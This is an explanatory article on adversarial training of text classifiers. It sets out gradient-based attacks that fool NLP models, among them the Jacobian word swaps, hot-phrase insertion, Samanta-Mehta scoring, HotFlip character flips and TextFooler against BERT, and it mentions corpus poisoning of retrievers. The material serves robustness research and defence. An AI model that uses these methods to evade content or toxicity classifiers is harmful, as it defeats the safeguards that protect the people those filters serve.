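# Adversarial Training of Text Classifiers with Crafted Examples and Perturbed Word Embeddings

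## Text classifiers, word embeddings and adversarial examples

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text to one of a fixed set of categories. It might sort film reviews into positive and negative, or news articles by topic. Adversarial training trains a classifier on inputs altered to raise its error, usually alongside the unaltered ones. The method comes from image recognition. Some people use it to make a classifier hard for an attacker to fool. Others use it only to lower the error rate on ordinary texts, as a form of regularisation, which is any measure that stops a model from fitting its training data so closely that it does worse on new data.

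The method is awkward to carry over from images to text because a word, unlike an image, cannot be changed by a tiny amount. This difficulty is easiest to see by following a text through a classifier.

### From words to a label

A classifier first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks each one up in a fixed vocabulary. The simplest numerical form of a token is a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 in the token's place and a 0 everywhere else. *Semi-supervised Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Categorization via Region Embedding* (Johnson and Zhang, 2015) gives an example with a vocabulary of three words, "I", "it" and "love", in which the phrase "love it" becomes (0, 0, 1) followed by (0, 1, 0). Real vocabularies have tens of thousands of words, so their one-hot vectors are very long and almost entirely zeros. These vectors also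 carry no information about meaning, because every word is equally far from every other, so "good" is no closer to "great" than to "Tuesday".

A word embedding is the vector of real numbers that a model uses to represent a word or token. The model stores these vectors in a table with one row per vocabulary entry, and multiplying a word's one-hot vector by the table selects that word's row. The rows are much shorter than the one-hot vectors. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, used 128 numbers per word with a dictionary of 10,000 words, while Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, used 256 or 512. Training adjusts the table along with the rest of the model, so words that occur in similar contexts tend to get similar rows.

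The embeddings then go, in order, into a network that can handle sequences. In the early work this was a recurrent network, which keeps a state vector $h$ and updates it at every word:

$$h^{(t)} = \phi\left(h^{(t-1)}, v^{(t)}; w\right)$$

Here $v^{(t)}$ is the embedding of the $t$-th word, $\phi$ is a fixed nonlinear function, and the weights $w$ are the same at every step. Plain recurrent networks are hard to train on long texts because the training signal passes back through hundreds of these updates and tends to vanish or explode. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, adds a memory cell and three gates, which control how much of the new word enters the cell, how much of the old content stays, and how much of the cell's content goes into the state. To summarize the text from these states, Miyato and colleagues used the output at the end of the sequence, whereas Papernot and colleagues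 averaged over all the words.

A final layer turns that summary into one score $z_k$ per class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

With two classes and scores of 2 and 0, the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the model's probability for the correct label $y$, written $L(\theta, x, y) = -\log p(y \mid x; \theta)$, where $x$ is the input and $\theta$ denotes the model's weights. In this example, the loss is 0.13 if the first class is correct and 2.13 if the second is. Training repeatedly takes a batch of labelled texts, computes how the loss changes with each weight, and moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

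Transformers later replaced LSTMs in most of this work. A transformer processes all the tokens together, and in each layer self-attention updates every token's vector with information from the others. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) described an influential transformer with a vocabulary of 30,000 word pieces and either 110 million or 340 million parameters. They trained it in two stages. In pretraining, which needs no labels, the model processed some 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia. It learned to predict a randomly chosen 15% of the tokens, most of them masked, from the words on both sides, and to predict whether one sentence followed another in the original text. In fine-tuning, they added a new softmax layer on top of the output for a special marker that opens every text, then adjusted all the weights on labelled data for a particular task. Fine-tuning takes at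 most an hour on a single Google TPU for any result in the paper. A transformer still begins with a table of embeddings, which matters for adversarial training. BERT adds two more vectors to each token's embedding, one for the token's position and one for the sentence it belongs to.

### Gradients with respect to the input

Ordinary training keeps the text fixed and adjusts the weights using $\nabla_\theta L$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing this gradient, can also hold the weights fixed and compute $\nabla_x L$, the gradient with respect to the input. Each component of $\nabla_x L$ is the rate at which the loss changes as one input number increases. For a picture, there is one component per pixel, and together they show how to change the pixels to increase the classifier's loss.

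*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), by Christian Szegedy and colleagues, introduced the term "adversarial examples" for images altered in this spirit. The changes were too small for a person to notice, yet the network's prediction changed. Finding them required an expensive optimisation for each image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

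$$\eta = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

The formula follows from the fact that, for a small perturbation $\eta$, the loss at $x + \eta$ is roughly $L(\theta, x, y) + \eta \cdot \nabla_x L$. If no input number may change by more than the norm bound $\epsilon$, this sum is largest when every number moves by the full $\epsilon$, upwards where its gradient is positive and downwards where it is negative.

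The damage can be large because many small changes add up. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, the step shifts the output by $\epsilon m n$. With 1,000 inputs, weights averaging 0.1 and an $\epsilon$ of 0.01, the output moves by 1 although each input moves by at most 0.01. Goodfellow and colleagues tested the step on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. With an $\epsilon$ of 0.25, a simple softmax classifier had an error rate of 99.9%, and a stronger network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits.

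They took this as evidence that neural networks fail because they are too linear. However, *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks are more nonlinear along the line from an image to its adversarial version than in random directions, which is the opposite of what the linear explanation predicts. The method does not depend on this explanation because it only needs the gradient to point toward a harmful perturbation, and in practice it does.

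### Training against the worst case

Goodfellow and colleagues then trained networks on the altered images. Their loss gave equal weight to the ordinary loss and the loss on the perturbed input, and they kept recomputing the perturbations to target the current weights. On MNIST, adversarial training reduced a large network's test error from 1.14% to an average of 0.78%. For the same kind of network, the error rate on fast-gradient examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. The method therefore acted as both a regulariser and a partial defence, though the trained network was still highly confident in its remaining mistakes.

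Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the procedure its now standard form:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \right]$$

The inner maximization is the attack, which searches an allowed set $S$ for the perturbation $\delta$ that raises the loss most on each example. The outer minimization is the training, which searches for weights that keep the average of these worst-case losses low. No one can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so every practical method approximates it. The fast gradient sign method does this in one step. The outer step is then ordinary training on the perturbed input.

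If the loss is small for every perturbation in the set $S$, then no attack within $S$ succeeds, but attacks outside $S$ still might. For images, researchers usually let $S$ contain all changes below some small size, reasoning that a person would not notice them and so the correct label stays the same.

### Why text needs something else

When the words of a sentence are encoded as one-hot vectors, a small perturbation cannot turn one word into another. Any two of these vectors differ by 1 in two places, so the distance between any two words is $\sqrt{2}$. Adding a fast-gradient step of 0.01 to (0, 1, 0), for example, might give (0.01, 0.99, −0.01), which does not represent any word.

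Switching to embeddings has limited benefit. The vectors are now continuous, but the vocabulary still supplies only a finite number of them, spread thinly through a space of hundreds of dimensions. Suppose that embeddings have only two components, with "good" at (1.0, 0.2), "decent" at (0.8, 0.5) and "bad" at (0.9, −0.3). A step of 0.1 in each component might move "good" to (0.9, 0.1). No word has that embedding, and the nearest word is still "good", at a distance of 0.14, while "bad" is 0.4 away. Rounding to the nearest word therefore undoes the perturbation, and a step long enough to reach another word is too long for the linear approximation behind it to be reliable.

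Even a successful swap can change a text's meaning, a problem that images mostly avoid. In their survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019) point out that readers notice changed words easily and that one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. If deleting "not" from a review flips its correct label, a classifier that changes its answer has made no mistake. A small number of edits therefore doesn't guarantee a small change in meaning, and text has no obvious counterpart to the $S$ used for images.

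Researchers have responded in two ways. Some, such as Papernot and colleagues, keep to real text and use the gradient to choose which words to replace, and with what, to raise the loss. This produces a crafted example, which is a real text altered by changing, adding or removing words or characters so that a classifier gets it wrong. Others, such as Miyato and colleagues, add a small vector directly to the embeddings. This embedding perturbation allows the same mathematics as for images, but the altered input doesn't correspond to any text a person could write.

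### What an attacker can see

Whether that drawback matters depends on the threat model, the assumptions about what an attacker knows and can do. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) uses the term evasion for attacks that modify the inputs of a trained model. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its weights, and can compute input gradients. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe the resulting labels or confidence scores.

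Black-box attackers can compensate for their limited access by querying the target many times, training a substitute model on its answers, and attacking the substitute, as Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues (2022) outline in *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP*. This can work because adversarial examples often transfer between models. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* had already reported that images crafted against one network also misled others, even some trained on different data.

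An attacker of either kind who can only submit text gains little from an embedding perturbation, because the embeddings are inside the model. But the people training a classifier have white-box access to it and can perturb any layer.

### Labelled and unlabelled text

The loss in the min-max formula contains the correct label $y$, so basic adversarial training needs labelled texts. Labelling takes human effort, while raw text is plentiful. Semi-supervised learning uses a small set of labelled examples and a larger set of unlabelled ones. One method is pretraining. In *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning*, Dai and Le (2015) trained an LSTM on unlabelled text, either to predict the next word or to reproduce its input, and then used the resulting weights to initialise a classifier. BERT is also pretrained on unlabelled text, at a larger scale. Another method is to add a training loss that doesn't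 need labels. Virtual adversarial training does this by penalising changes in the model's own prediction.

Six datasets account for most of the comparisons between these methods. Lengths are average words per text, except for AG News, where the figure is the length of the longest text.

| Dataset | Task | Classes | Labelled | Unlabelled | Test | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Sentiment of film reviews | 2 | 25,000 | 50,000 | 25,000 | 239 |
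| Elec | Sentiment of electronics reviews | 2 | 24,792 | 197,025 | 24,897 | 110 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | Sentiment of film review snippets | 2 | 9,596 | 7,911,684 | 1,066 | 20 |
| RCV1 | Topic of Reuters news articles | 55 | 15,564 | 668,640 | 49,838 | 153 |
| DBpedia | Category of Wikipedia entries | 14 | 560,000 | none | 70,000 | 49 |
| AG News | Topic of news articles | 4 | 120,000 | none | 7,600 | longest 181 |

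The figures for the first five datasets come from Miyato and colleagues. Zhang, Zhao and LeCun (2015) built the AG News and DBpedia datasets in *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*. The maximum length for AG News comes from *An Innovative Word Encoding Method For Text Classification Using Convolutional Neural Network* (2019).

Johnson and Zhang list 75,000 unlabelled reviews for IMDB because they count the 25,000 training reviews again with the labels removed. Their Elec set is also slightly larger than the one Miyato and colleagues used, which had no duplicate reviews. Rotten Tomatoes has no unlabelled texts, so the nearly eight million in the table are Amazon film reviews, of which Miyato and colleagues used only those under 25 words. DBpedia and AG News can be used for semi-supervised learning only if some labels are hidden. *Reinforced Co-Training* (2018) kept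 10% of the training set labelled, set aside another 10% for validation and treated the rest as unlabelled.

The test sets also differ in how small a difference they can detect. On IMDB, with an error rate near 6%, the standard error from the choice of test reviews is about 0.15 percentage points. On a single Rotten Tomatoes split, with an error rate near 17%, it is about 1.2 points, and a one-point improvement means classifying only 11 more snippets correctly. Rotten Tomatoes has no standard test set, so Miyato and colleagues divided the data randomly themselves, and they repeated the division five times to make the result more stable.

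## Using gradients to choose which words to change

An attacker trying to mislead a classifier can use gradients to choose which word to change and what to replace it with. Gradients measure saliency, which is how strongly the model's output or loss responds to a given word, and they also indicate which replacements would raise the loss. They do not show whether the altered text is grammatical or keeps its meaning, so the attacker needs separate rules for both. Four methods from 2016 and 2017 combine a gradient score, a search over possible edits and such rules in different ways.

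### The Jacobian attack on recurrent networks

Papernot and colleagues attacked an LSTM that classified film reviews as positive or negative. They used the Jacobian, which is the table of derivatives of every output $f_j$ with respect to every input $x_i$:

$$J_f[i,j] = \frac{\partial f_j}{\partial x_i}$$

The fast gradient sign method differentiates the loss, which requires a label, while the Jacobian contains the derivatives of the model's outputs. The outputs used were the scores that enter the softmax function instead of the final probabilities, because the derivatives are then more stable to compute.

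Backpropagation relies on the chain rule, which needs a computation without loops, and a recurrent network feeds its state back into itself. Papernot and colleagues removed the loop by unfolding the network, which means substituting the formula for the state into itself until only the first state remains. With the weights left out, the third state becomes

$$h^{(3)} = \phi\left(\phi\left(h^{(1)}, v^{(2)}\right), v^{(3)}\right)$$

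A 71-word review passes through 71 successive steps that share the same weights, and the chain rule gives the derivative of the output with respect to any word's embedding.

For word $i$ and the currently predicted class $y$, the entry $J_f[i,y]$ is itself a vector, with one number for each of the 128 components of the embedding. Where a component is positive, increasing that number raises the score of class $y$. A good replacement therefore differs from the present word in the opposite direction. Hardly any word lies exactly in that direction, so the algorithm looks through the dictionary $D$ for the word whose signs match best:

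$$w = \arg\min_{z \in D} \left\| \mathrm{sgn}(x_i - z) - \mathrm{sgn}(J_f[i,y]) \right\|$$

It puts this word in the text, runs the classifier again, and moves on to another word if the prediction has not changed.

In the two-component embeddings used earlier, "good" was at (1.0, 0.2), "decent" at (0.8, 0.5) and "bad" at (0.9, −0.3). Suppose that both components of the Jacobian for the positive class are positive at "good". Subtracting "decent" from "good" gives (0.2, −0.3), which matches the Jacobian's sign in one component. Subtracting "bad" gives (0.1, 0.5), which matches in both, so the algorithm picks "bad". The algorithm does not exclude words that reverse the meaning, and because it compares only signs, a component with a tiny derivative counts as much as one with a large derivative.

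The attack changed the prediction on all 2,000 training reviews, replacing an average of 9.18 words in reviews that averaged 71.06 words, or about 13% of the text. However, the classifier had badly overfitted these reviews, with an accuracy of 100% on them and only 78.21% on 500 test reviews. Papernot and colleagues gave no attack figure for the test reviews. The output was also ungrammatical. Their example begins "Excellent wouldn't rent this one", where "Excellent" has replaced "I". A reader would still take the review as negative, but would immediately notice that something was wrong.

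The published algorithm selects a word in the sequence without first ranking the words by saliency. In a second experiment, on a network that mapped one sequence of numbers to another, Papernot and colleagues used the size of each step's Jacobian entries to choose which steps to alter. Doing the same for reviews would probably have reduced the number of words changed.

### Finding the phrases that matter

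In *Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2017) began by asking where in a text to make changes. They mainly attacked the character-level network of Zhang, Zhao and LeCun, trained on DBpedia. They first applied the fast gradient sign method directly to its one-hot character vectors. This changed the network's label for a description of a Suzuki motorcycle from Means of Transportation to Company, but it also filled the spaces with stray letters, producing strings such as "aisaaadualepurposecmotorcycle".

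They then used the gradients only to find important phrases. For each training text, they computed the gradient of the loss with respect to every character's vector and marked the 50 characters with the largest components as hot. A word with at least three hot characters was a hot word, and adjacent hot words formed a hot phrase. The most frequent hot phrases in a class are candidates to insert when pushing a text towards that class. For the Building class, the top three were "historic", "building" and "church". Hot phrases in the text under attack, found the same way, are the places to edit because they contribute most to the current prediction.

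The edits needed human judgement. Inserting "historic" before "principal stock exchange of Uganda" changed the classifier's prediction from Company, with 99.7% confidence, to Building, with 88.6% confidence. When one phrase was not enough, Liang and colleagues added a sentence containing several, either a true fact from the web or an invented one that readers could not easily disprove. The classifier labelled a text about a light aircraft as Film after they added that the aircraft had appeared in an American romantic movie. They also replaced hot phrases with common misspellings, such as "flim" for "film", and removed inessential adjectives and adverbs. Removal was weak on its own. Deleting "British" from "seven-part British television series" lowered the confidence in Film from 95.5% to 60.5% but did not change the prediction. In another text, a removal, an insertion and a misspelling each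 failed alone but changed the prediction when used together.

Liang and colleagues crafted 26 examples on DBpedia, each aimed at a class chosen in advance, averaging 2.5 inserted phrases, 1.0 modified phrases and 0.6 removed phrases. They then gave 23 students 20 texts each, half of them altered. The students classified 94.2% of the originals and 94.8% of the altered texts correctly, and they located only 12 of 594 changes. So the edits were subtle and left the topic clear. But each example took about 15 minutes to make, and they reported no success rate over a whole test set, so the experiment doesn't show how often an attacker could find such a text.

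Gradients may not be needed for this search. Liang and colleagues repeated it without them, replacing each word in turn with spaces and recording how much the classifier's confidence fell. About 80% of the frequent hot phrases were the same as those found with gradients. The gradient search took 116 hours for all the DBpedia classes, while the replacement method took 107 hours.

### Scoring words by their contribution

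Samanta and Mehta (2017), in *Towards Crafting Text Adversarial Samples*, automated the editing. They scored each word $w$ by how much the probability of the current class $y$ falls when they delete the word from the text $s$:

$$C(w,y) = p(y \mid s) - p(y \mid s \setminus w)$$

If the deletion alone changes the predicted class, the score is instead the old class's probability before the deletion plus the new class's probability after it, which puts such words near the top of the ranking. Computing this score takes one run of the classifier per word, which is slow for a long review. Samanta and Mehta therefore approximated it with a gradient, which a single backward pass supplies for all the words:

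$$C(w,y) \approx -\nabla_w L(s,y)$$

The minus sign makes sense because the classifiers, which were convolutional networks, took word counts as input. Deleting one occurrence of a word lowers its count by 1, so the loss changes by roughly $-\nabla_w L$. A large positive value means that removing the word would hurt the prediction. The deletion score is a difference in probability and the gradient score is a difference in loss, but the algorithm uses them mainly to rank the words.

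The algorithm works down the ranking and edits one word at a time until the predicted class changes. If the word is an adverb with a high score, the algorithm deletes it, since a sentence usually remains grammatical without its adverbs. Otherwise it searches a pool of candidates for the one that contributes least to the current class. If the original word is an adjective and the candidate is an adverb, it inserts the adverb before the adjective. Otherwise it replaces the original word with the candidate.

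The pool contains synonyms, typos that happen to be real words, such as "god" for "good", which a spell checker would miss, and genre keywords. "Hilarious" is praise for a comedy but an insult for a horror film, and a classifier that ignores genre treats it the same way in both. To find such words, Samanta and Mehta counted words separately for action films, comedies and dramas. For a positive comedy review, they looked for words typical of positive comedy reviews but of negative reviews in the whole dataset. A genre keyword can replace a word only if both are the same part of speech.

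| Dataset and candidates | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Texts changed successfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, with genre keywords | 74.53% | 32.55% | 90.64% |
| IMDB, without genre keywords | 74.53% | 57.31% | 42.76% |
| Twitter, predicting the author's gender | 63.43% | 50.10% | 58.53% |

Accuracy fell by less than the share of texts whose predictions changed, probably because the algorithm starts from the classifier's prediction even when it is wrong. With two classes, changing a wrong prediction makes it right. This matters here because the classifiers already had a high error rate, about 25% on IMDB.

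Samanta and Mehta also ran their own version of Liang and colleagues' method, and it changed only 0.64% of the IMDB reviews. They warned that their version might not be exact, because the original paper does not fully explain its rules. The comparison is therefore poor evidence against the original method, which relied on careful manual editing.

The algorithm's edits may also change a review's actual sentiment. In a positive review of a vampire film, it changed "a real winner" to "a real whiner", replaced "vicious" with "horrible" and deleted "interesting". The sentence about the winner no longer contains any praise. The review as a whole is probably still positive, since it mentions a "good story" and recommends the film to vampire lovers, and a reader might take "whiner" for a typo. In a three-word review, the same swap would leave nothing positive. Genre keywords are riskier because the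 algorithm selects them for being typical of the opposite class overall. They also account for much of the drop in accuracy, which fell only to 57.31% without them.

Samanta and Mehta did not ask people to label the altered reviews. They reported an automatic similarity score between original and altered texts, which averaged 0.92 with genre keywords and 0.97 without. An altered review can score this high even if people would label it differently from the original, since one or two words can decide the verdict of a long review.

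### HotFlip and the loss of a single swap

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, found a way to score every possible swap at every position with one gradient. They wrote a swap, or flip, as a vector. To change the character at position $i$ from $a$ to $b$, the vector $v$ has −1 in the place for $a$, +1 in the place for $b$ and 0 everywhere else. Adding it to the one-hot encoding gives exactly the encoding of the new text, so there is nothing to round. The estimated change in the loss is

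$$L(x+v) - L(x) \approx \nabla_x L \cdot v = \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{i,b}} - \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{i,a}}$$

This uses the same linear approximation as the fast gradient sign method, but each step ends on a real character. One forward and one backward pass give all the derivatives, including those for characters not in the text, so the attacker can rank positions and replacements together.

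For a model with embeddings, the same estimate is $(e_b - e_a) \cdot \nabla_{e_i} L$, the dot product of the gradient and the difference between the new and old embeddings. Unlike the sign matching of Papernot and colleagues, it accounts for the size of each component. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) applies the formula to a language model's written reasoning, to find the token swaps that would most harm another model trained on that text.

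HotFlip can also insert and delete characters. An insertion shifts the rest of the word one place to the right, so Ebrahimi and colleagues treated it as a flip at every position from the insertion point to the end of the word. They added up the estimates for these flips and divided by the length of the combined vector, so that edits would not score higher just because they involved more flips.

#### One flip worked by hand

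In a simple example, the vocabulary has three words, and each adds a fixed amount to a classifier's positive score: 2 for "great", 1 for "fun" and −2 for "dull". The negative score is always 0. The text "great fun", whose correct label is positive, has a positive score of 3. The softmax function gives the positive class a probability of 0.953, and the loss is 0.049.

The derivative of the loss with respect to the positive score is the probability minus 1, or −0.047. Multiplying it by each word's contribution gives the derivatives for the one-hot inputs, which are the same at both positions: −0.095 for "great", −0.047 for "fun" and 0.095 for "dull". The estimated increase in loss from flipping "great" to "dull" is therefore 0.095 − (−0.095) = 0.19. The actual increase is 1.26, since the new text "dull fun" has a score of −1 and a loss of 1.313.

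| Flip | New text | Estimated change in loss | Exact change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| "great" to "dull" | dull fun | 0.19 | 1.26 |
| "fun" to "dull" | great dull | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| "great" to "fun" | fun fun | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| "fun" to "great" | great great | −0.05 | −0.03 |

The estimate ranks the four flips correctly, but its value for the best one is nearly seven times too small. When a classifier is confident and correct, its loss is almost flat, and the gradient at that point does not reflect how steeply the loss climbs further on.

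The gap between the estimated and actual rise in loss can be much wider in a real network. Liang and colleagues published the derivatives for their change from "film" to "flim", which amounts to two character flips. Combining these derivatives as HotFlip does gives an estimated rise of 0.07 in the loss for the class Film. The confidence in Film fell from 99.6% to 1% or less, so the loss actually rose by about 4.6 or more.

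#### When the order is wrong too

An attacker can tolerate errors in the estimated size of each swap's effect as long as the swaps are ranked correctly. In the three-word example the ranking was always right, because each word contributes separately. In a deep network a word's effect depends on the other words, so the ranking becomes unreliable. Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024), in *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, compared the gradient ranking with the true one for a model that retrieves passages for queries. The gradient identified the best swap only 9% of the time, though it came within the top ten 58% of the time.

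A model's owner can also distort the ranking on purpose. *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020) describes a sentiment classifier whose gradients were manipulated to highlight stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of"). HotFlip then tried to flip all the stop words before it reached the words that mattered.

These results suggest using the gradient to shortlist words and then computing the exact loss for each one. *White-to-Black* (Gil, Chai and colleagues, 2019) tested this approach on a character-level classifier of toxic comments. Standard HotFlip needed 4.5 character flips on average to change a prediction. Checking a shortlist reduced this to 3.2, but each attack took almost three times as long. Random flipping needed 56 flips, so even an unreliable gradient is far better than none.

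#### Searching for several flips

One flip is often not enough, and the best pair of flips may not include the best single flip. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore used beam search, which keeps the $b$ most promising altered texts at each step and extends each of them by one more flip. They recomputed the gradient for each of these texts so the new estimates took the earlier flips into account.

Using gradients, a beam search of width $b$ takes on the order of $br$ forward passes and as many backward passes to make $r$ flips. Computing the exact loss of every candidate would take on the order of $brL|V|$ forward passes, where $L$ is the number of characters in the text and $|V|$ is the size of the alphabet. With a beam width of 10, 10 flips, 200 characters and an alphabet of 70, the gradient method takes about 100 forward and 100 backward passes, compared with 1.4 million forward passes for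 the exact computation.

The benefit of a wide beam depends on the text. Gil and colleagues found that a beam of 10 reduced the average number of flips from 13.8 to 4.5, but nearly all of the gain came from comments that repeated the same profanity many times. On the other 85% of comments, the average fell only from 2.24 to 2.16. Any search that judges one edit at a time will also miss some combinations of edits. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) gives the example of a double negative, which needs two changes to have its effect.

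#### Results on characters and on words

Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a character-level classifier on a tenth of the AG News test set, using a beam width of 10 and changing at most 10% of the characters. They allowed an edit only if it produced a string outside the vocabulary, because turning one real word into another is more likely to change the meaning. The attack changed an average of 4.18% of the characters. It succeeded on more than 90% of the articles, even when success required the classifier to give a wrong label with at least 90% confidence. In one article, changing "mood" to "mooP" was enough to change the label from World to Science/Technology.

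A character-level model is vulnerable to this because it computes an embedding for any string of letters. When "local" was changed to "loral", the model gave "loral" an embedding close to those of "moral" and "coral", and "local" was not among its five nearest neighbours. A word-level model would treat "loral" as an unknown word.

Ebrahimi and colleagues had crowd workers label 600 articles that the classifier had originally classified correctly. Half had been altered so that the classifier now got them wrong. The workers' median accuracy was 87.49% on the clean articles and 85.71% on the altered ones. This drop of less than two points is good evidence that the edits left the topic intact.

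Ebrahimi and colleagues then tried replacing whole words, using a sentiment classifier for single sentences from film reviews. They required the old and new words to be the same part of speech and to have embeddings that point in nearly the same direction (a cosine similarity above 0.8). They did not replace stop words or swap a word for another form of itself. Changing one or two words caused the classifier to misclassify only 41 sentences, 2% of those it had got right. Several of these changes put stronger praise into a scathing review, such as replacing "good" with "terrific" in a sentence that approves only of the film's name. The researchers concluded that such examples pose less of a threat to word-level models.

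Success rates are higher under looser rules. Asthana, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *TCAB*, ran twelve ready-made attacks against classifiers built on BERT and two other transformers. Their version of HotFlip succeeded on 36% of the IMDB reviews it attempted and 42% of the sentences in SST-2, another film review dataset. Some of these successes may not be real mistakes by the classifier, because changing the words may have changed what the text means.

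### Whether a crafted text keeps its label

If an edit changes a text's correct label, as deleting "not" from a review did in the earlier example, the classifier is right to change its answer too. Madsen and colleagues call a text edited this way a counterfactual, and use "adversarial example" only for an edited text that keeps its label.

An error can also occur when an edit changes the true label but not the classifier's prediction. Samanta and Mehta suggest adding "extremely" to "The movie was fair". They reason that the new sentence is negative, but a classifier that gives the adverb little weight would not change its prediction. But it is doubtful that most readers would take "extremely fair" as a complaint, and if they would not, the unchanged prediction is not an error.

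Evidence from human readers suggests that character edits usually preserve meaning, probably because readers can recover a misspelt word from its context. Crowd workers labelled news articles for HotFlip, and Gil and colleagues ran a similar check on toxic comments. Their annotators judged 89.8% of the original comments and 87.6% of the altered versions to be toxic.

Replacing a whole word can change a text's correct label. Asthana and colleagues collected five ratings for each of 5,581 texts from successful attacks, some of which changed characters and others whole words. In the three sentiment datasets, only 48.3% to 52.4% of the altered texts kept their original label. One attack, for example, changed "the acting is amateurish" to "the acting is enthusiastic". In the three datasets of abusive comments, about 81% did, perhaps because an insulting comment often remains insulting after one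 word changes.

Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, found much higher figures for IMDB reviews, with between 82% and 93% of the successful examples from four automated word-level attacks keeping their sentiment. Part of the difference arises because Mozes and colleagues left out texts with an average rating exactly in the middle of the scale, whereas Asthana and colleagues counted a positive or negative text with a middling median rating as having lost its label. The two studies also used different sets of attacks, so neither range applies to word substitution in general.

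Mozes and colleagues also had 43 crowd workers try to fool the classifier by changing single words in reviews while preserving their meaning. The workers succeeded on about half of the reviews, but only 58% of the reviews that fooled it kept their original sentiment. Since people who understood the text and tried to preserve its meaning still often changed the sentiment, similarity rules based on embeddings are unlikely to prevent this.

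In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) applied a stricter test by asking people about individual word substitutions. From the answers, they estimated that 96% to 99% of the successful attacks they studied did not preserve the meaning. This estimate is compatible with the figures from Mozes and colleagues, because a review can lose some of its meaning and still be clearly positive or negative. But it suggests that many successful attacks work by giving the classifier odd or damaged text, and that their success rates overstate how easily a sensible rewording would fool it.

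The problem is worse if a developer retrains the classifier on crafted texts, because each text normally keeps its original label. If "the acting is enthusiastic" is labeled negative, the classifier learns to wrongly associate "enthusiastic" with negative sentiment.

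## Training classifiers on crafted texts

The usual defence against crafted texts is to train the classifier on them. Wrong labels can make this training less effective, as the last example showed. When the texts are crafted also matters, because a text that fools the classifier may no longer fool it after its weights change.

### Crafting once or at every step

Ivgi and Berant (2021), in *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training*, distinguish two procedures. In offline augmentation, a developer trains a classifier, alters the training texts to fool it while its weights stay fixed, and then trains a new classifier on the original and altered texts. In online augmentation, the attack runs during training. Half of each batch is original texts, and the other half is texts altered to fool the current version of the classifier.

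Online crafting is closer to the min-max formula, in which the weights must do well on the worst inputs for those same weights. In offline crafting, the developer searches for the worst inputs only once, and for a classifier that they then replace. Suppose an attack on a character-level classifier keeps succeeding by changing "film" to "flim". After retraining on those texts, the network treats "flim" as "film", but an attacker who repeats the search may find that "fiml" works just as well.

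The drawback of online crafting is that it takes a lot of computation. Ivgi and Berant allowed the attack they used in training up to 1,000 runs of the classifier per text, and an online method has to repeat the search throughout training.

### Retraining on a fixed set of altered texts

Samanta and Mehta altered their training texts with their own attack and retrained the existing network on them. On IMDB, accuracy on clean test reviews rose from 74.53% to 78.00%, and accuracy on altered reviews rose from 32.55% to 78.46%. On the Twitter data, accuracy on altered texts rose from 50.10% to 60.07%, while clean accuracy fell from 63.43% to 61.68%. Samanta and Mehta took the small gap between accuracy on clean and altered IMDB reviews as a sign that the retrained network had generalised well.

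That conclusion depends on which network the altered test texts were meant to fool. If Samanta and Mehta made them against the old network and did not remake them for the new one, the figures show only that the new network avoids the old one's mistakes. An attacker could run the algorithm on the new network, and the 78.46% does not measure how well it would resist that attack.

Samanta and Mehta do not say whether they remade the altered texts after retraining, but the IMDB result suggests that they didn't. The retrained network was slightly more accurate on altered reviews than on clean ones. A fresh attack could produce this only by correcting more predictions than it spoiled, even though right predictions outnumbered wrong ones by more than three to one. Reuse of the old texts is a simpler explanation. Those texts may even have been easier to classify than clean reviews, since the attack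 inserts words typical of the opposite class, and a network trained on many such reviews could learn to discount those words or treat them as a clue.

The gain on clean IMDB reviews is also hard to interpret, because retraining does not always help. When Samanta and Mehta retrained on texts from their version of Liang and colleagues' method, accuracy on clean reviews fell to 68.14%.

### Old attacks and fresh attacks

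Si, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Better Robustness by More Coverage*, showed that testing a model on texts altered to fool another model can make it look far more robust than it is. They fine-tuned BERT on IMDB and attacked it with TextFooler, which replaces words with synonyms until the prediction changes, and accuracy fell to 3.48%. They then fine-tuned BERT twice more on the same ordinary reviews, changing only the random seed. These two models had no defence, yet they correctly classified 76.64% and 76.23% of the reviews altered to fool the first model. When TextFooler attacked each new model directly, accuracy fell to 1.64% and 2.46%.

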